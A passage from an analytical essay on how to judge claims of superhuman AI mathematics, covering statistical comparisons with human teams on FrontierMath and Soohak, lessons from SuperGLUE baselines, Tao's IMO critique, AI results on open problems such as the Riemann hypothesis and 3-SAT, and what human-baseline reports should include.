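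*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) contains a definition close to beating the combined score. Its highest level, superintelligence, requires a system to outperform groups of experts by a statistically significant margin, on the same tasks and under the same price limits. The level has other requirements too, such as continuing self-improvement, but the test of the margin can stand alone:

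m = (share solved by AI − share solved by experts) ÷ (s ÷ √N)

Here N is the number of problems and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two results on each problem. A system wins if m is at least about 2.

In the FrontierMath competition, o4-mini solved three fewer problems than the human teams did between them. This gives an m of about −1.8, so the teams' lead would not have counted as significant either. A model that solved all eight problems the teams solved would have needed at least four more, or 12 of the 23, to pass.

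Gemini-3-Pro solved eight more of Soohak's 79 problems than the teams did together. Whether that lead is significant depends on how many problems the teams solved that Gemini missed. If they solved four, Gemini must have solved 12 that they missed, and m is just over 2. If they solved five or more, the lead is not significant.

A specialist with days to work would be much harder to beat than any of these teams. Hiring one specialist for each of the 23 competition problems, at $150 an hour for up to 40 hours each, would cost at most $138,000.

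No system can be more accurate than the mathematical community on FrontierMath, the Soohak Challenge set or First Proof, because someone had to solve each problem before it could enter the benchmark. The community's score is therefore 100%, apart from faulty problems, and the 100% that Epoch now lists as the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is a tie. A system could still solve such problems faster or more cheaply than people.

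### Breadth and depth

Morris and colleagues separate how well a system performs a task from how many tasks it can perform. They classify AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman because it does this one task better than the top scientists. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman across virtually all human activities, which excludes AlphaFold. The paper raises the question "compared to which humans?" but leaves the details to others.

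The same distinction matters within mathematics. Suppose a benchmark covers ten fields equally, and ten specialists each solve 90% of the problems in their own field and 5% of those in the other nine. A model solves 60% in every field. Each specialist scores 13.5% overall, so the model's score is more than four times that of any specialist. Yet in every field the model scores 30 points below that field's specialist, and the ten specialists together would solve at least 90% of the benchmark.

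Morris and colleagues describe superhuman performance as a level "that no human can match". By that definition, the model in the example is superhuman if the task is the whole benchmark, but it isn't superhuman in any single field.

Epoch AI said that models were very likely already superhuman on the full FrontierMath benchmark if knowledge counts. This was a claim about breadth, since no mathematician knows all the fields the benchmark covers. Epoch chose the competition problems to test depth instead, but about four advanced problems per field are far too few to compare a model with specialists, such as topologists on topology.

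The models' abilities are also uneven. Son and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro led in algebra, number theory and analysis, while xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast led in geometry and probability. Together, the tested models left 124 of Soohak's 340 Challenge problems unsolved. On the 99 flawed problems, the best model averaged 49%. The human teams did not try these, so nobody knows whether mathematicians are better at noticing that a question makes no sense.

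### Lessons from language benchmarks

Researchers who test language understanding had a similar argument a few years earlier. By 2023 the best systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular collection of reading and reasoning tests. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) examined how the benchmarks' creators had measured human performance and concluded that claims of superhuman performance were unfounded.

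On almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only a sample of the questions, in one case 3%, while the systems answered them all. Some human scores came from a majority vote among several workers, and others were an average of individual scores. Workers' known pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and researchers had not disclosed pay for some tasks. Some official answers were wrong, and there was often little information about the participants or their instructions.

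The two mathematics tests avoid some of these faults:

| Fault | FrontierMath competition | Soohak test |
|---|---|---|
| People and systems answer different questions | Same 23 problems | Same 79 problems |
| Inconsistent human scores | Average and combined scores, both labelled | Team and combined scores, both labelled |
| Low or unknown pay | $33 an hour, plus prizes | $76 an hour |
| Errors in the answer key | Errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 | Serious errors in at most 5%, by the organisers' estimate |
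| Missing details about people and conditions | Entry rules and the general mix of experts and undergraduates | Degrees and medals by team, but conditions varied between sessions |

Tedeschi and colleagues consider the most glaring fault to be testing humans and models on different questions. Neither mathematics test had this fault when it was held, but it arises whenever someone compares a new model's score on the full benchmark with the 2025 teams' results.

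Pay was higher than in any of the language tests, although $33 an hour is still low for someone with a doctorate in mathematics.

Errors in a language benchmark's answer key can raise a system's score, because the system can learn misleading patterns from its training data that also occur in the test and get credit for an answer that a careful reader would reject. This is much less likely with FrontierMath, whose problems are new and mostly private, so errors in its answer key mostly lower everyone's score.

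Tedeschi and colleagues also object that many language tests assume a single right answer when competent people disagree. This objection mostly doesn't apply to mathematics, since a well-posed problem has one correct answer. Their demand that systems explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman still applies, and FrontierMath and Soohak's Challenge set give no credit for explanations from people or models.

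Most of the faults in the language tests lowered the human scores. In the FrontierMath competition, Epoch's choice of problems raised the human scores, while the short session lowered them. Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that the language tests could not show that people were still ahead, and the same caution applies to the idea that people would regain the lead on a longer mathematics test.

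### Tao's argument about the olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that their experimental models had each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Terence Tao responded that a score like this depends so heavily on the test conditions that it means little without them. He made the point with human contestants, who work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. He asked what would happen if the leader of a six-student team did some of the following:

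- gave the students several days for each problem;
- rewrote the problems in a form that was easier to work with;
- allowed calculators, algebra software, textbooks and internet searches;
- let all six work on the same problem and share their partial progress;
- suggested promising approaches and steered students away from dead ends;
- collected six solutions to each problem and submitted only the best;
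- quietly withdrew the team if none of the solutions was good enough.

The students would still have written every solution. But a team that might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these modified rules. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported AI results unless the companies had disclosed their methods in advance.

The companies could reply that they had kept to the contestants' time limits. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and that it read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs, and the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's.

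This answers Tao's points about tools and clock time, but he had anticipated part of this answer. In one version of his example, the students get only four and a half hours, but the leader puts them in a machine where they experience months or years. A model that follows many lines of reasoning at once has a similar advantage. Google said its system explored several solutions in parallel and had access to a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO questions, neither of which a contestant has in the exam room.

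This matters a great deal for claims that a model is better than a particular medallist, but much less for claims that AI can do olympiad mathematics at all, because the great majority of school students would probably score close to zero even with extra time, textbooks and five teammates.

Tao's list also describes the two team tests well. The teams could use software, search the web and work together, all of which the IMO forbids. The combined score also involves selecting the best answer, using an answer key that Tao's team leader doesn't have.

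### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem needs no separate human baseline, because the human score is already zero. But solving one is not enough to be superhuman, since every mathematician who proves a new theorem has also done something no one had done before, often because no one had tried. A solution is evidence of superhuman ability only when many capable people have worked on the problem for a long time.

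Reports of AI successes are also subject to a selection effect, because AI systems can attempt thousands of open problems and only the successes attract attention. Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* describes how Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 with an equation short enough for a tweet. That was a major result, but a conjecture with a short counterexample may be unusually well suited to a machine that can test many candidates. A list of such successes favors AI in the same way that the First Proof authors' perfect score favors humans.

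The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is much less open to that objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that over three decades people had named this problem in advance as the one whose solution would signal dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it to come in 2035.

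Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20, 2026. He had found it with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four further checks, including one with an independently written checking program, found no errors.

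The proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work over several months, and doubts that current AI could have done it without him. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same model the problem without an expert. The proof does show that a mathematician and a model together did what the mathematical community had failed to do for 167 years.

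An earlier result on the same subject needed much less human help. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Claude found a new lower bound in the theory around the hypothesis, but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude, and his messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

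The strongest case for AI alone is a result from October 2026 about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n for any algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm can also count the assignments that work. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and the proof is also written in Lean.

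Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for years, so on this problem an AI system met the strictest of the five standards without a mathematician's guidance. This is evidence of great depth on one problem, but it doesn't show that the same model would beat a specialist on most problems, or how often it fails on open ones. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine comparison between Alpöge's months of guidance and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Calculating a success rate from such a collection would also require the number of problems the model tried.

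Neither Lean proof gives mathematicians the understanding they would expect from a good paper. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with AI assistance, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements without fully proving any of them. The 3-SAT paper's page has a label stating that people understand "some parts". If superhuman mathematics includes explaining a result to other mathematicians, these proofs do not yet meet that standard, although their correctness is not in doubt.

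### What a human baseline should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that developers sometimes describe a model as above the human average without saying which humans they mean. Its rules cover the participants' number, qualifications, recruitment and working conditions, along with several other details that would make claims about "superhuman" mathematics easier to judge.

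Developers should state what score would count as strong evidence of a capability, and whether they chose it before the test. For mathematics, this means naming one of the five standards in advance. Epoch's forecast gave a human range of 30–50% but didn't specify which standard to use.

Developers should also report how many problems they used, how they picked them from the full set, how many runs they did, and how uncertain the scores are. For the human results, they should give enough statistics to show the spread and describe how they got people to perform well, for instance through pay, prizes or practice. All of this belongs in the same document as the model's score, so a company that compares its new model with the 2025 teams should repeat the details of that competition instead of citing only the percentage.

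Developers without a human baseline should offer another point of comparison. This applies to every current score on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

Epoch AI's article on the FrontierMath competition describes the participants, the choice of problems, the prizes and the spread of scores, but gives no confidence intervals and no token limit for the model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* grades only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could still get full marks. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend also publishing each participant's individual answers, which would help with this. Other researchers could then calculate an average, a best score, a combined score or a majority vote from the same data. They could also re-mark the answers if an official answer turned out to be wrong.
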